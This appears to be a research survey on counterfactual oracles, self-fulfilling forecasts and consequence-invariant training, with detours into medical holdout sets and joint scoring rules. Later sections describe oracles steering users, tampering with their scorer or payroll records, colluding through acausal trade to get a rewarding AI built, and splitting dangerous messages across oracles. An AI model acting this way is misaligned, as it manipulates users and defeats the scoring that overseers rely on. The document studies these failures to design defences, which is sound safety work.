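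One participant in Armstrong's contest suggested using an insurance fund to pay users for erased answers, which would be affordable because erasures are rare. Money may fairly compensate a user who misses a share-price forecast, but it is a poor substitute for a medical warning.

### Patients without a risk score

Medical holdout groups, whose doctors receive no risk scores, involve the same trade-off. In *Holdout Sets for Safe Predictive Model Updating*, Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues work out how large such a group should be for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy condition involving high blood pressure. Aspirin lowers the risk but carries a slight risk of its own, and a score called ASPRE helps doctors decide who should take it.

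A deliberately exaggerated example shows how retraining without a holdout group could cause harm. Some women have a 60 percent risk under ordinary care, which falls to 2 percent when the score alerts their doctors and nearly all the women take aspirin. A model retrained on these women rates them as low risk. Their doctors then stop giving them special attention, and their true risk rises to 70 percent, higher than if the score had never existed.

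A larger holdout group makes the next score more accurate and leaves more women without the present one. Let N be the number of pregnancies between updates and n the number held out. Let k₁ be the average cost of having no score, and k₂(n) the average cost of having a score from a model trained on n women. The total cost is

k₁n + k₂(n)(N − n).

If k₁ and k₂(n) both measure the shortfall from a perfect score, and k₂(n) falls as c/n for some constant c, the total shortfall is lowest at n = √(cN/k₁). Quadrupling the population then only doubles the optimal size of the holdout group, so the share of people who go without a score halves. By the same reasoning, an advisor could lower its erasure rate as it gained users.

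Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues consider a population of 5 million with 80,000 pregnancies a year and an update every five years, or 400,000 pregnancies between updates. One estimation method gives a best holdout size of 12,684, about 3 percent of those pregnancies, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 10,811 to 14,556. Another gives 13,313. The estimated risk of pre-eclampsia is 2.354 percent in the holdout group, whose members get no score, and 2.034 percent among women with a score. This means about 41 extra cases in the holdout group, out of about 8,177 cases overall. The researchers used published summaries and synthetic data because the original patient records aren't public, and they assumed that doctors give aspirin to the tenth of women with the highest assessed risk.

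The ethical objection is that doctors would knowingly withhold a useful score. In a randomized drug trial, doctors are supposed to be genuinely unsure which treatment is better. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, point out that a holdout group generally lacks this justification, because a score is only worth updating if it helps patients. Asking for volunteers would respect patients' choices, but volunteers differ from other patients, so a model trained on them would work less well for everyone else. Selecting patients at random without consent avoids that bias but takes away their choice. Selecting whole hospitals at random gives patients in the same place the same care, but makes care depend on where people live.

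Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that the alternatives harm more people. Assuming, among other things, that true risks drift gradually and unpredictably, they prove that the harm from never updating a score, or from retraining it on patients whose treatment it has influenced, grows at least in proportion to the population. With a fixed updating schedule, the harm under the holdout method approaches that of an ideal procedure that learns the same risks without withholding any scores. HealthDay's *No Universally Effective Model Updating Approach Available in ICU Setting* (2023) describes a simulation using data from 130,000 critical-care admissions, in which a model that predicts deaths lost 9 to 39 percent specificity (its ability to recognize patients who will survive) after retraining. Yet *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models*, a systematic review, found signs that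 many models in clinical use have no updating strategy.

Chislett and colleagues judge whether a holdout group is acceptable by how much a missing score could harm a patient. They find one easier to defend for SPARRA, a Scottish score that estimates the risk of an emergency hospital admission within a year and is a small part of what a family doctor considers. The Epic Sepsis Model checks hospital patients every 15 minutes for a life-threatening reaction to infection, and in their view withholding its warnings would be a gross violation of research ethics even if patients had consented. By that standard, a developer could erase forecasts about jobs much more readily than answers about chest pain. Chislett and colleagues also note that the dilemma tends to get harder as the stakes rise, because inaccurate scores are most dangerous in the same settings as missing ones.

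### Forecasts for actions nobody takes

Advice usually concerns a choice. The user with the job offers wants one forecast for staying and another for leaving, but she can only do one. Under erasure she decides without seeing either forecast, so the oracle gets hardly any training on options that people rarely take without advice. Its forecasts for those options may be badly wrong, and a user who reads them can't tell.

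If the developer scores the forecasts that users read, every option users take produces data, but the incentive to slant the forecasts returns. In 2010 Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm studied a decision maker who asks one expert to forecast the result of each action and then takes the action with the most attractive forecast. They proved that no symmetric scoring rule, which rewards accuracy regardless of which outcomes are good, can guarantee honest forecasts and the best choice in this situation.

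Hudson (2024) repeats their example in *Joint Scoring Rules*. One action leads to a good outcome with probability 0.5 and the other with probability 0.25. The expert receives the logarithmic score. If the expert is honest, the decision maker takes the first action, and the expected score is ln 0.5, or about −0.69. If the expert instead claims that the first action has a 0.2 chance of success and tells the truth about the second, the decision maker takes the second, and the expected score rises to 0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.75 ln 0.75, or about −0.56. The lie raises the score because the worse action has the more predictable result. Nobody takes the first action, so the false claim about it is never tested.

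Yiling Chen and colleagues found a remedy in 2011. The decision maker chooses at random, giving every action a known, nonzero probability, and divides the expert's score by the probability of the action taken. If an action with a 1 percent chance is taken, the score is multiplied by 100. On average, the forecast for each action then counts equally, however likely the action is, so the expert gains nothing by influencing the choice.

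Hudson lists the drawbacks. People often can't commit to taking a terrible action, even rarely, and they may not know the exact probabilities of their choices. Very small probabilities also require a great deal of training data. Suppose the job advisor's developer randomized users' choices only after erasures, and gave an unpopular option a 1% chance. The option would come up once in 10,000 consultations, or about 37 times a year, and those users would have to keep or leave a job because of a random draw.

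### Forecasters in competition

Hudson's own remedy, the joint scoring rule, needs at least two forecasters. Each one's reward is its accuracy score minus the average score of the others. With two forecasters, the first receives

S₁ = s(p₁, o) − s(p₂, o),

where s is an ordinary strictly proper scoring rule, o is the outcome, and p₁ and p₂ are the two forecasts for the action taken. The second receives the same amount with the opposite sign. If the decision maker switches to a more predictable action, both accuracy scores can rise together, but a gain they share cancels out of the rewards.

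In Othman and Sandholm's example, suppose both forecasters falsely give the better action a 0.2 chance of success. The decision maker takes the worse action, and both forecasters receive zero. If one of them switches to the honest forecast of 0.5, and the decision maker believes the more hopeful forecast for each action, she takes the better one. The honest forecaster's expected logarithmic score is then −0.69 and the other's is −0.92. The honest forecaster gains 0.22 and the other loses 0.22, so when both are lying, each has a reason to switch to honesty.

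Hudson proves that this holds generally. In every equilibrium, where no forecaster could do better by changing only its own forecasts, the decision maker takes the action she would choose if she knew the truth, and all the forecasters are honest about that action. The proof assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities and that the decision maker judges each action by its most favourable forecast. With two forecasters, she can average their forecasts instead, provided her preferences meet a standard consistency condition. Hudson also proves that any symmetric rule with this guarantee must be zero-sum, so developers are unlikely to arrive at one by accident.

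Forecasters have less incentive to be accurate about actions that the decision maker doesn't take, because they generally gain nothing from it. She can strengthen that incentive by choosing at random among only the actions she would accept anyway.

The list of actions must also be detailed. Hudson imagines a professor choosing between restaurants. A forecast of a disappointing lunch at one of them might lead the professor to order something cheap there, which would make the forecast come true. Listing each dish separately would remove this influence but make the list much longer. However, the decision maker can repeatedly compare the two halves of the list and discard one, so a million actions require only about 20 comparisons.

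Hudson tested joint scoring in an artificial world with eight actions and eight outcomes. A randomly initialized neural network set the true probabilities, and a simulated decision maker was more likely to choose actions with better forecast results. The training method let models learn from their influence over the choice. Without competition, a model became very accurate about whichever action the decision maker took. Its accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then dropped sharply, and the decision maker's utility stopped improving. Models that competed with copies of themselves became more accurate on both measures, and utility kept rising.

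A second experiment began with models that had already learned to manipulate the choice. Competition between two differing forecasts from the same model reduced the manipulation faster and further than training that ignored the forecast's influence. Competition against an identical copy reduced it no better than that training did. Hudson speculates that differing forecasts helped because they led the decision maker to try more of the actions.

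The results held when the scoring rule and the number of forecasters changed, but they all come from this toy world. Hudson has yet to test the method on real data or extend the proofs to forecasters with different information. Joint scoring would spare users the losses of erasure, since every user gets an answer and every outcome can be used for training. But its guarantee is narrower, because the proofs assume the decision maker's preferences are fixed and so don't cover an advisor that can change what the user wants.

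### Predicting human work

Armstrong's contest offered $1,000 in prizes for questions that would be safe to ask and still useful. *Contest* itself suggests asking which of a million AI safety projects to fund. The oracle names the team it expects to beat the others most consistently. The funders promise that if they don't see its answer, they will pick two teams at random, fund both for a year and compare their work. Chen and colleagues also use random choice, but here it happens only after an erasure, when a bad pick costs a year's funding. The funders would never try most of the projects, so the oracle would have to judge them by their resemblance to the few it had seen tested.

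In *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* (2020), Armstrong gave the counterfactual-oracle prize to Wei Dai. The best entries asked an oracle to predict what people would have achieved if they had done difficult work themselves. One of Wei Dai's entries asks the oracle to predict the best posts that will appear on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for safety research, during a future period. After an erasure, researchers write their posts as usual, and a program measures how closely the hidden prediction resembles the most popular ones. Another participant proposed having people promise to write, a week later, the most useful message they could send to their past selves, and asking the oracle to predict that message.

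These questions relax the limit on what a program can check, because the finished human work serves as the right answer. They also make erasure worthwhile, since at a 1 percent erasure rate people do the work once for every 99 predictions they read. However, they require a more complicated scorer, and Wei Dai acknowledged that an oracle might produce text that attacks the model measuring similarity. The predictions also stay close to what people could do unaided. Evan Hubinger's entry, which won a smaller award, would extend what people could do by letting the person who does the work consult the oracle on smaller questions.

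Armstrong also awarded $150 to a participant called cousin_it for finding a flaw. If a hostile AI gained control in the world where the answer stays hidden, the oracle might accurately predict a message written by that AI. Oracles with overlapping forecasting periods could relay such messages from further and further in the future. A precaution against this relay came out of the discussion. After an erasure, people stop using oracles until the erased forecast has resolved. The job advisor has ten erasures a day and waits a year for each outcome, so under that rule it would shut down on its first day. If it ever reopened, it would shut down again within hours.

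## How influence returns despite hidden scoring

A counterfactual oracle gains nothing by steering as long as its answers cannot affect its score. Erasure hides the scored answer, but people may still read other answers that bear on the same outcome. Repeated questions and rival forecasters cause this problem even if the oracle does not scheme, so they would affect an ordinary forecasting service today. Some common ways of selecting models also reward influence over later questions, even in very simple learners. Deliberate attacks on the scorer and tacit cooperation between oracles require a system that can reason about its own situation.

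### Asking again after an erasure

One of the fictional companies in Armstrong and O'Rorke's experiment earns 6 if nobody sees a forecast and 7.8 if investors read a forecast of 6. An oracle that learns only from hidden answers should therefore forecast 6. But when its answer is erased, investors might put the same question to a second counterfactual oracle. If they read that oracle's forecast of 6, the company earns 7.8. The scorer then compares the first oracle's hidden answer with 7.8, so the first oracle learns to forecast earnings that the second oracle's forecast has influenced.

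Armstrong and O'Rorke describe the difference using two erasure events, E₁ and E₂, one for each oracle. The investors want 𝔼[F | E₁, E₂], the average outcome when both answers stay hidden, which is 6. The first oracle learns 𝔼[F | E₁], the average outcome when its own answer stays hidden, whether or not the second oracle's does. If the second oracle's answer stays hidden 1 percent of the time, that average is 0.99 × 7.8 + 0.01 × 6, or about 7.78. A third oracle in reserve would raise the first one's forecast to about 8.9, and many more would raise it close to 10.5, the only forecast that comes true when people read it.

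For these companies, the drift would help readers. It does harm when several forecasts could come true, because the habit of asking again then helps determine which one does. This habit also restores the incentive to steer the outcome if the same model gives both answers, because a version of the model whose second answer makes the outcome more predictable will score better on its hidden first answer.

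Rubi Hudson, who proposed the joint scoring rule, analysed these problems with Johannes Treutlein in an essay for the AI Alignment Forum. They expect that in practice people will ask again, perhaps in other words or by breaking the question into parts. Answers to different questions can also be logically connected, so a published answer to one may reveal the hidden answer to another. If the forecast for the user with the job offers is erased, she might ask what her present employer will be paying her in a year, and the reply would tell her much of what the erased forecast would have.

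A developer could refuse to discuss a topic with a user until the outcome is known, but the user can still ask another company's chatbot. Suppose half the users whose forecasts are withheld do so, and the other chatbot's advice raises their probability of staying to 0.95. If 60 percent of users would stay without any advice, 77.5 percent would stay in the hidden episodes. The first oracle would have no incentive to steer anyone, but its forecasts would reflect another system's steering.

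Another fix is to score an answer only if every answer to the same question stayed hidden. If each answer independently has a 1 percent chance of being hidden, two answers both stay hidden once in 10,000 cases and three once in a million, so the oracle would have almost nothing to learn from. Its answers would also describe an odd world in which someone keeps asking and never gets a reply. Making one random draw per user and topic to decide whether answers are hidden avoids both problems, because rewording the question cannot change the result. The service must then recognize which questions belong to the same topic.

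### Two companies forecasting one price

The problem can arise even when nobody repeats a question. Hudson and Treutlein imagine OpenAI and DeepMind each consulting a counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle makes its forecast as if nobody will see it, but takes into account that people will read the other oracle's forecast.

Suppose a chip will cost $100 if nobody publishes a forecast. If buyers read forecasts averaging p dollars, they stockpile, and the price becomes 60 + 0.5p. A lone counterfactual oracle would forecast $100. With two oracles, if one publishes $100, the other does best by forecasting $110. The first then does best with $115, and the second with $117.50. They settle at about $120, the fixed point where the forecast makes itself true, even though each oracle ignores its own effect on the price. If each forecast is independently erased 1 percent of the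 time, both are occasionally hidden together, which slightly lowers the point where they settle, to $119.60.

Changing the imagined situation helps less than one might expect. Suppose each oracle forecasts a world in which it does not exist. If there are five, each forecasts a world with four, in which each oracle forecasts a world with three, and so on. In the chip example, that chain gives $118.75. Even a single oracle can set off such a chain. If people bring it an important question, it has evidence that they want an oracle's answer and would probably build another oracle if it did not exist. That oracle would reason the same way.

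When there are several fixed points, the starting forecast can determine which one is reached. Heitzig gives the example of a founder whose investors read forecasts of her start-up's success. Forecasts of 10, 80 and 90 percent would all come true, although the middle one is unstable. Without a forecast, her chance is 40 percent. If investors read a forecast of 40 percent, Heitzig's formula puts her real chance at 31 percent. Using each result as the next forecast gives 23, then 17, and eventually 10, though a forecast of 90 percent would have been just as accurate. This is less worrying than an oracle that selects fixed points to suit itself, because no oracle preferred the low result, but the founder is no better off.

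Even two simple statistical models would fail this way if each learned from prices that the other's forecasts had moved. The most direct repair is to use one shared random draw to hide every company's forecast at once, which would return both oracles' forecasts to $100. But competitors would have to agree on the draw, and the whole market would go without forecasts during an erasure.

Hudson and Treutlein also consider asking what would happen in a world where nobody can build an oracle. That removes the interaction, but developers cannot train a system on a world where no real episodes take place. A world without AI could still produce useful safety research, but it would be a poor guide to policies for delaying advanced AI. It is also hard to say which systems count as oracles, since trading programs can cause a crash and people can inflate an asset bubble without any machine. They more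 modestly propose replacing the oracle in the imagined world with a simple model that gives fixed probabilities. If this stand-in always forecast $100 for the chips, the oracle would forecast $110 and stop there. Developers would have to choose the stand-in themselves, because an oracle that could influence the choice could influence its own score.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, handle self-fulfilling forecasts differently. Their predictor estimates what would follow from publishing each possible forecast. If several would come true, separate code chooses among them by criteria that people have written down and can audit. If none would, the code can pick the one that comes closest. Heitzig offers the set-valued rule as a criterion for this choice that requires no discretion, but notes that the rule produces a set, while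 the code publishes a single answer. Bengio and colleagues state their safety guarantee only for a single predictor and leave deployments with several interacting predictors to future work.

### What a model learns from answers without effects

Training rewards a model's answers, and models with different aims can give the same answers. Hudson and Treutlein begin with an oracle trained on historical data, which its predictions never influenced. It might learn to predict the real world, including people's reactions to its answer, or a world in which it gave no answer. It might also learn to predict a world containing some oracle without recognizing that oracle as itself. All three aims fit the historical data equally well and lead to different predictions only after release.

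Erasure, which hides an answer from its readers, can distinguish some models that historical data cannot. Suppose a company earns 6 without a forecast, but 10.5 when people read a forecast of 10.5. A model that predicts what will happen once its answer is read would answer 10.5. When erasure hides that answer, the company earns 6 and the squared error is 20.25. A model that predicts what would happen if no one read its answer has no error. Training on answers hidden during live use therefore favours the intended behaviour, but only for questions like those that have come up in erased episodes.

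Hidden scoring does not determine why the model gives the intended answers. Hudson and Treutlein call an oracle consequence-blind if it ignores a prediction's effects when choosing it, and consequence-aware if it takes them into account. Predicting an imaginary world does not by itself make an oracle consequence-blind. People who argue about whether Superman would beat Harry Potter know the fight is fictional, but they may still choose an answer that impresses their friends. Likewise, an oracle asked to predict a world in which nobody reads its prediction could know that people will read it, and choose the prediction for its effect on them.

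Developers could aim for either of two kinds of model. The first has a counterfactual objective, which means it represents the real world, including its own place in it, but its goal concerns only the world where nobody reads the answer. The second has a picture of the world that leaves out its own influence. Erasure is a plausible way to train the first kind. Hudson and Treutlein think the second would be safer but much harder to build. Developers would have to find and remove the model's knowledge of itself, or censor its training data so thoroughly that it could never infer its situation. Even learning that machines can make predictions might be enough for it to do so.

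A consequence-blind model could still predict the real world. It might include a full description of the computer it runs on without linking that computer to its own choice of answer. To predict what the computer will print, it might simulate a copy of itself, which simulates another copy, until the chain settles on some fixed point, though nobody knows which one. Replacing the copy with a rough guess at its answers would end the chain and give a single prediction.

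A model that does learn to predict the real world might still not choose forecasts for their effects. Suppose forecasts of 80 percent and 30 percent would each be accurate if published. A model that maximizes its expected score would choose 80 percent, because its expected squared error is 0.16 rather than 0.21. A model that simply reports its estimate would not favour either. Hudson and Treutlein suggest that training may favour simple reporting, since maximizing a score requires the same estimates plus further calculation. They offer no experimental evidence for this, and conclude that an oracle that ignores all its effects is ideal but unlikely to arise by default.

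These distinctions matter mainly for general-purpose language models used as oracles, because their training data already describe AI systems and their users. A small statistical forecaster has no representation of itself that could affect its predictions.

### Influence over later questions

An oracle whose objective extends beyond the current episode has an incentive to influence what people ask next. Hudson and Treutlein point out that the direction of this influence depends on details nobody chose. A system that maximizes its total accuracy scores better if people ask many easy questions in quick succession, while one that minimizes its total error scores better if they stop asking.

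Erasure does little to stop such a system from steering users. Suppose a job advisor hides 1 percent of its answers and minimizes its total loss. Shifting its forecast from 0.6 to 0.65 adds 0.0025 to its expected loss if the answer stays hidden. If the user reads the answer, the shift may make her next question easier to predict, but that benefit counts only if the advisor's later answer stays hidden. A low erasure rate therefore reduces both the penalty and the benefit. The shift lowers the advisor's total expected loss if it reduces the expected loss on one later question by just over 0.0025. Hiding 10 percent of answers would raise that threshold only to 0.0028.

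In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether learners meant to maximize only immediate reward would also pursue later reward. In one test, a learner repeatedly chose to cooperate or defect, and its reward depended on both its current choice and its previous one.

| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
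|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round but loses a full point in the next. A short-sighted learner should therefore defect every time, and ordinary training almost always produced that behaviour. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With this change, large populations often learned to cooperate, even though each learner's own updates still used only the present reward. The same thing happened in a forecasting test, where an inaccurate forecast of one number made another number vary less later.

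Selection over a longer period explains part of this, because learners that had invested in their own future scored better by the time they were compared. But cooperation also appeared when learners were compared after every step. Krueger and colleagues' explanation is that a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the last round too, so cooperation correlates with high rewards even though it lowers the present one. The correlation also misled Q-learning, a simple method that keeps a running estimate of each action's reward. Without any outer selection, and set to ignore future rewards, it cooperated about 80 to 90 percent of the time in three runs out of five.

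Their proposed remedy, context swapping, rotates learners among separate copies of the environment so that one learner's investment benefits the next learner to arrive. This reduced cooperation almost to the ordinary level in most settings, but cooperation still reached 20 percent with ten learners and a comparison after every step. Context swapping did not work well in a simulated news service, where articles changed readers' interests and their willingness to return. There, population-based training improved accuracy faster but also changed the readers more. The extra change appeared only in recommenders with more than 60 percent accuracy, which suggests that weak models may pass a test that stronger ones fail. The researchers designed the simulation so that readers could change, so we cannot infer from the result how easily real readers change.

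These learners were tiny, so this failure can occur without a highly capable system. A forecasting service could introduce it by choosing between model versions based on their performance in use. Comparing versions only on hidden answers would not prevent it, because answers that users read last month can affect the outcomes used to score this month's hidden answers.

Gradient descent without outer selection does not directly favour such investment, but Evan Hubinger gave another reason for doubt in the discussion of Wei Dai's post. Many systems already plan over several steps within an episode. If the boundary between episodes is blurred, as it is in the real world, such a system may naturally learn to keep planning past it. An oracle that gives one answer per episode has no such steps, so it is more likely to be short-sighted than a chatbot that holds long conversations.

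### Attacks on the scorer

The guarantee of honesty fails if the oracle can manipulate its scorer. For the job forecast, it could exploit a bug in the program that computes its loss, or tamper with the payroll records that supply the outcome.

Even a model that tries to match the true outcome, rather than just lower its recorded loss, may be unsafe. Wei Dai noticed that if it escaped confinement, it might change the outcome to match its prediction. A safe model would have to minimize its real error while treating the outcome as beyond its control, even when it isn't. Wei Dai called this a rather unnatural kind of agent for training to produce. It is close to what Hudson and Treutlein mean by consequence-blind.

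Paul Christiano replied that gradient descent does not push a model towards such an attack. A successful attack does stop further updates, but so would any other interference with training. He therefore regarded the danger as part of the wider problem that a model may learn a different goal from the one its training rewards. Classifying the danger this way does not solve it, and a developer still has to check which goal the model learned.

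Wei Dai also describes a case in which the oracle attacks nothing but foresees that a hostile AI or government will seize control of its reward signal before the outcome is due. The oracle then earns the most reward by giving whatever answer the hostile party will reward, and that answer could harm the user who reads it. Short forecasting periods leave less time for such a takeover, but they also rule out questions about next year.

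Even a system too weak to attack its scorer deliberately can come to exploit it by accident. If the scorer records unreadable answers as having no error, ordinary training may produce some by chance and then reinforce them. A simple scorer protects better against such accidents than against a system that can search for faults in the computer running it.

### Cooperation without communication

Two oracles might also help each other without communicating. The idea comes from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, used the name superrationality for cooperation in such games between players who know that they reason alike. Because they can expect to make the same choice, both choose to cooperate. *Acausal trade*, a LessWrong reference page, extends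 this to agents that have no contact. Each predicts what the other wants and does it, expecting the same in return.

Armstrong later argued that this kind of reasoning could defeat his own design. Suppose two counterfactual oracles each embed in their answers the plans for an AI that would reward the other oracle. If erasure hides the first oracle's answer and people read the second's, they may build the AI it describes, which then gives the first oracle a perfect score. The second oracle benefits in the same way when its answer is the hidden one. Each oracle thus helps the other in a world where it earns no reward itself, in return for help in a world where it does.

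If each oracle's answer is erased independently 1 percent of the time, the other oracle's answer still reaches people in 99 percent of the cases in which the first is scored. Suppose a perfect score is 1 and a manipulative answer scores 0 when both answers are hidden. If people always build the AI, each oracle averages 0.99 under the arrangement, which beats honesty whenever honest forecasts would average less. Low erasure rates are good for users, but they also make the arrangement more attractive to the oracles. Two cooperating oracles could bring about a hostile AI that would never otherwise have existed, whereas the relay of messages that cousin_it described could only hasten one that was coming anyway.

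An oracle that considers only what its own answer causes would not enter such an arrangement with another of the same kind, but an oracle of a different design can draw it in. If the first oracle can tell that the other is certain to send the manipulative message, it expects the resulting AI to run the world. That AI will reward the manipulative answer, so the first oracle scores best by giving it too. A developer therefore cannot solve the problem by controlling how only one oracle reasons.

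In Armstrong's proposed repair, the oracle first assumes that it will give a harmless default answer and works out what the other oracle would do in that case. It then chooses its own best forecast while holding the other's behaviour fixed. An oracle that expects only the default answer has nothing to gain from sending a manipulative message, so the exchange breaks down. The repair fails if the other oracle can convincingly pretend that it will send the message regardless. It also makes the oracle slightly wrong about what the other will do, so an oracle that could redesign itself would have reason to remove the repair.

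Under a simpler rule, every oracle would assume that all oracles' answers stay hidden, including those of any built later. This would end both the trade and the search for fixed points, but developers everywhere would have to adopt it, and real training data for it would again require a common draw. Zero-sum scoring, as in Hudson's joint rule, would also leave two forecasters with nothing to trade, since one could gain only if the other lost. It could not constrain an oracle outside the arrangement, or an AI that had taken over the scorer.

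Low-bandwidth oracles, which choose from a short list of safe answers, can have the same problem without any unusual reasoning. Armstrong and O'Rorke consider a question with 1,024 possible answers when only messages of up to 5 bits seem safe. Two oracles could each supply half of the 10-bit answer. If nobody can check the first half before receiving the second, the two halves might combine into a dangerous message that earns both oracles a high reward. Checking and rewarding each half before asking for the next prevents this, but many questions can't be split into parts that can be checked separately.

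Copies of a single oracle could cooperate in a similar way. Hudson and Treutlein note that even an oracle whose objective covers only the current question might slant its answer, because doing so is evidence that its other copies slant theirs in ways that help it. Ordinary training cannot rule this out, because such an oracle behaves perfectly whenever its answers have no effect.

No experiment has shown oracles cooperating in this way. The full version would be very difficult, since each oracle must predict the other's reasoning, design a working AI and hide the plans in a forecast that people will act on. A user who asks a second chatbot is a far more immediate problem for a service that forecasts prices or jobs.

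## Training on a record the predictor cannot change

A counterfactual oracle has to hide some answers because the outcomes it forecasts have not happened yet. A developer who trains a forecaster only on past events can show users every answer. No forecast made today can change whether someone kept her job in 2023, so a forecaster scored on records from 2023 can improve its score only by being accurate. The developer can train on every recorded outcome and does not score the answers that users read.

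### Forecasters trained on past events

A language model generally knows nothing about events after its training data ends, so developers can ask it to predict events that have already happened. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) used such questions to train OpenForecaster8B, a small forecaster based on the open model Qwen3-8B. They started with about 248,000 news articles published between June 2023 and April 2025. One language model wrote up to three questions per article, and another discarded unclear questions and removed hints. This left 52,183 of about 745,000 questions.

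The main difficulty with a fixed record is that it contains the answers. More than 40 percent of the selected questions included the answer word for word, and training on such questions made the model worse at forecasting. Chandak and colleagues therefore rewrote or removed them. They also let the forecaster read only news articles published at least a month before the outcome.

For each question, the model gives an answer and a probability q that the answer is right. It earns 1 + 2q − q² if the answer is right and −q² if it is wrong, where the 1 is an extra point for a right answer. If the true probability is p, the average reward is p + 2pq − q², which is highest when q = p. Without the extra point, reporting q = p would earn p² on average, or 0.01 for a guess with a 10 percent chance of being right. A model trained that way answered "Unknown" about 40 percent of the time. With the extra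 point, the same guess earns 0.11 on average, and the share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4 percent.

The final test used 302 questions about events between May and August 2025, drawn from news outlets that had not supplied training questions. OpenForecaster8B had a better probability score than GPT-OSS-120B, a model with about 15 times as many parameters. It also answered more questions correctly than Qwen3-235B, though some other large models were slightly more accurate.

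Forecasters of this kind still have room to improve. In *Forecast-Dojo*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 230 past events, letting them read only news from before each forecast date. The best model had an average squared error of 0.546, against 0.498 for prediction-market prices, although traders may have had information the models lacked. Ye and colleagues also trained a smaller model on a larger one's research into earlier events. Its error fell from 0.924 to 0.749, and its accuracy rose from 34.8 to 42.8 percent. After training, the small model did slightly better than giving every outcome the same probability, which would score 0.771.

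Other developers train on questions that are still open. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* uses questions that resolve only after training, so that the model cannot look up the answers online. *FutureWorld* (2026) rewards forecasting agents with real outcomes from a live stream of questions. Training on open questions is as safe as training on a fixed record if nobody acts on the practice forecasts, but the incentive to steer returns if users read the forecasts that the developer scores.

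### Consequence-invariant training

Training an advisor on a fixed dataset does not remove every reward for steering. A developer could train ten versions of an advisor on old records, release them all and keep the one whose forecasts came true most often. That choice would favour a version that happened to make its users more predictable.

Consequence-invariant training also excludes this kind of selection, because it never uses the effects of a model's deployed answers to reward or select the model. This rule is central to Scientist AI, a proposed system that predicts without pursuing goals. In 2025, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggested fixing the training objective independently of the system's interactions with the world. Bengio and colleagues developed this idea into a formal safety argument in July 2026.

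Their predictor, Q, starts from a prior P₀, which assigns a probability to each possible causal explanation of the world. Conditioning the prior on a dataset Dₙ of n observations gives the posterior

Pₙ = P₀(· | Dₙ),

which contains the probabilities an ideal reasoner would hold after seeing the data. The training loss is zero only if Q matches Pₙ on every question. Pₙ can be wrong if the data are poor, but it does not depend on what anyone would like to happen.

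Most text enters the dataset as a record that somebody said something. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, give the example of a company that calls its product safe. The dataset records that the company said this, and the predictor must work out separately whether the product is safe. Bengio and colleagues hope this will keep the predictor from adopting the goals of the people whose words it learns from.

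The rule forbids favouring a predictor because of what its answers would cause, whether developers have observed those effects or only predicted them. It applies to the training objective, the way training updates the model and the choice between saved versions. Even a reward for preventing harm would break the rule.

The predictor may still learn to forecast the effects of its own answers. It treats a published answer as an intervention, written do(q), in which someone sets the published number to q. The intervention changes only its predictions about what follows, whereas an ordinary forecast of 0.95 that a user will stay in her job is also evidence about her past, since a good forecaster must have had reasons for it. No training signal may pass back through the published answer to the predictor. Developers could teach the predictor about the effects of its answers by running small experiments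 in which forecasts influence outcomes and adding the results to the dataset.

Bengio and colleagues also define the rule mathematically, as a symmetry. If we swap future outcomes that the prior and the past do not distinguish, training must treat a predictor and its swapped counterpart alike. In one of their examples, a marker moves one step left or right along a line, and any published probability between ¼ and ¾ that it will move right becomes the actual probability. A predictor could steer the marker to +5 by publishing a high probability of a move right whenever the marker is to the left of that point. But swapping left and right turns +5 into −5, so a predictor with the symmetry must make a move left at −3 as likely as it makes a move right at +3. It therefore cannot steer the marker to +5 from both places.

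The symmetry does not protect every outcome. A predictor that pulls the marker towards 0 from both sides also has the symmetry, because 0 is its own mirror image. A partly trained predictor will usually lack it because its errors are uneven, so Bengio and colleagues instead require the training process to be symmetric. They acknowledge that this is difficult to verify by observing a system's behaviour.

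### A bound on dangerous predictors

Real training only approximates Pₙ, so it could produce a predictor whose errors are dangerous. Bengio and colleagues ask how likely this is for a harmful event H that the designers specify, such as an AI escaping human oversight. Before an answer is released, external code called a guardrail queries the predictor for how much the release would raise the log-odds of H compared with saying nothing. If the increase reaches a set threshold, the guardrail withholds the answer. A predictor counts as dangerous if, despite the guardrail, its answers would together raise the log-odds of H under Pₙ by more than a limit, A_safe.

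The theorem states that at every step of training,

Probability(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

Both factors are defined by grouping predictors into bands with about the same training loss. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the networks have random parameters. C_bad is an upper limit on how much training can multiply the dangerous share within a band. After training, the dangerous share of each band is therefore at most R_shell times C_bad, and so is the average over all bands, which is the probability of a dangerous predictor. If R_shell were one in a billion and C_bad were 1,000, that probability would be at most one in a million.

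The argument for a small R_shell is that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that could harm 100 users over 100 critical messages each. The harm would occur only if the predictor misjudged all 10,000 messages as safe. If each error had an independent 1 percent probability, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They give this figure only for a sense of scale, and the theorem does not assume independence. But a neural network's errors are rarely independent. If one predictor in a thousand in some band had a general blind spot for slow psychological harm, that blind spot could cause all 10,000 errors, and R_shell would be at least 0.001.

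C_bad should be small because training contains no signal that favours dangerous predictors. Training could concentrate on them only if danger happened to be linked to something training does respond to, such as the shape of the loss. This argument is plausible, but the theorem assumes that a finite C_bad exists and gives no value for it.

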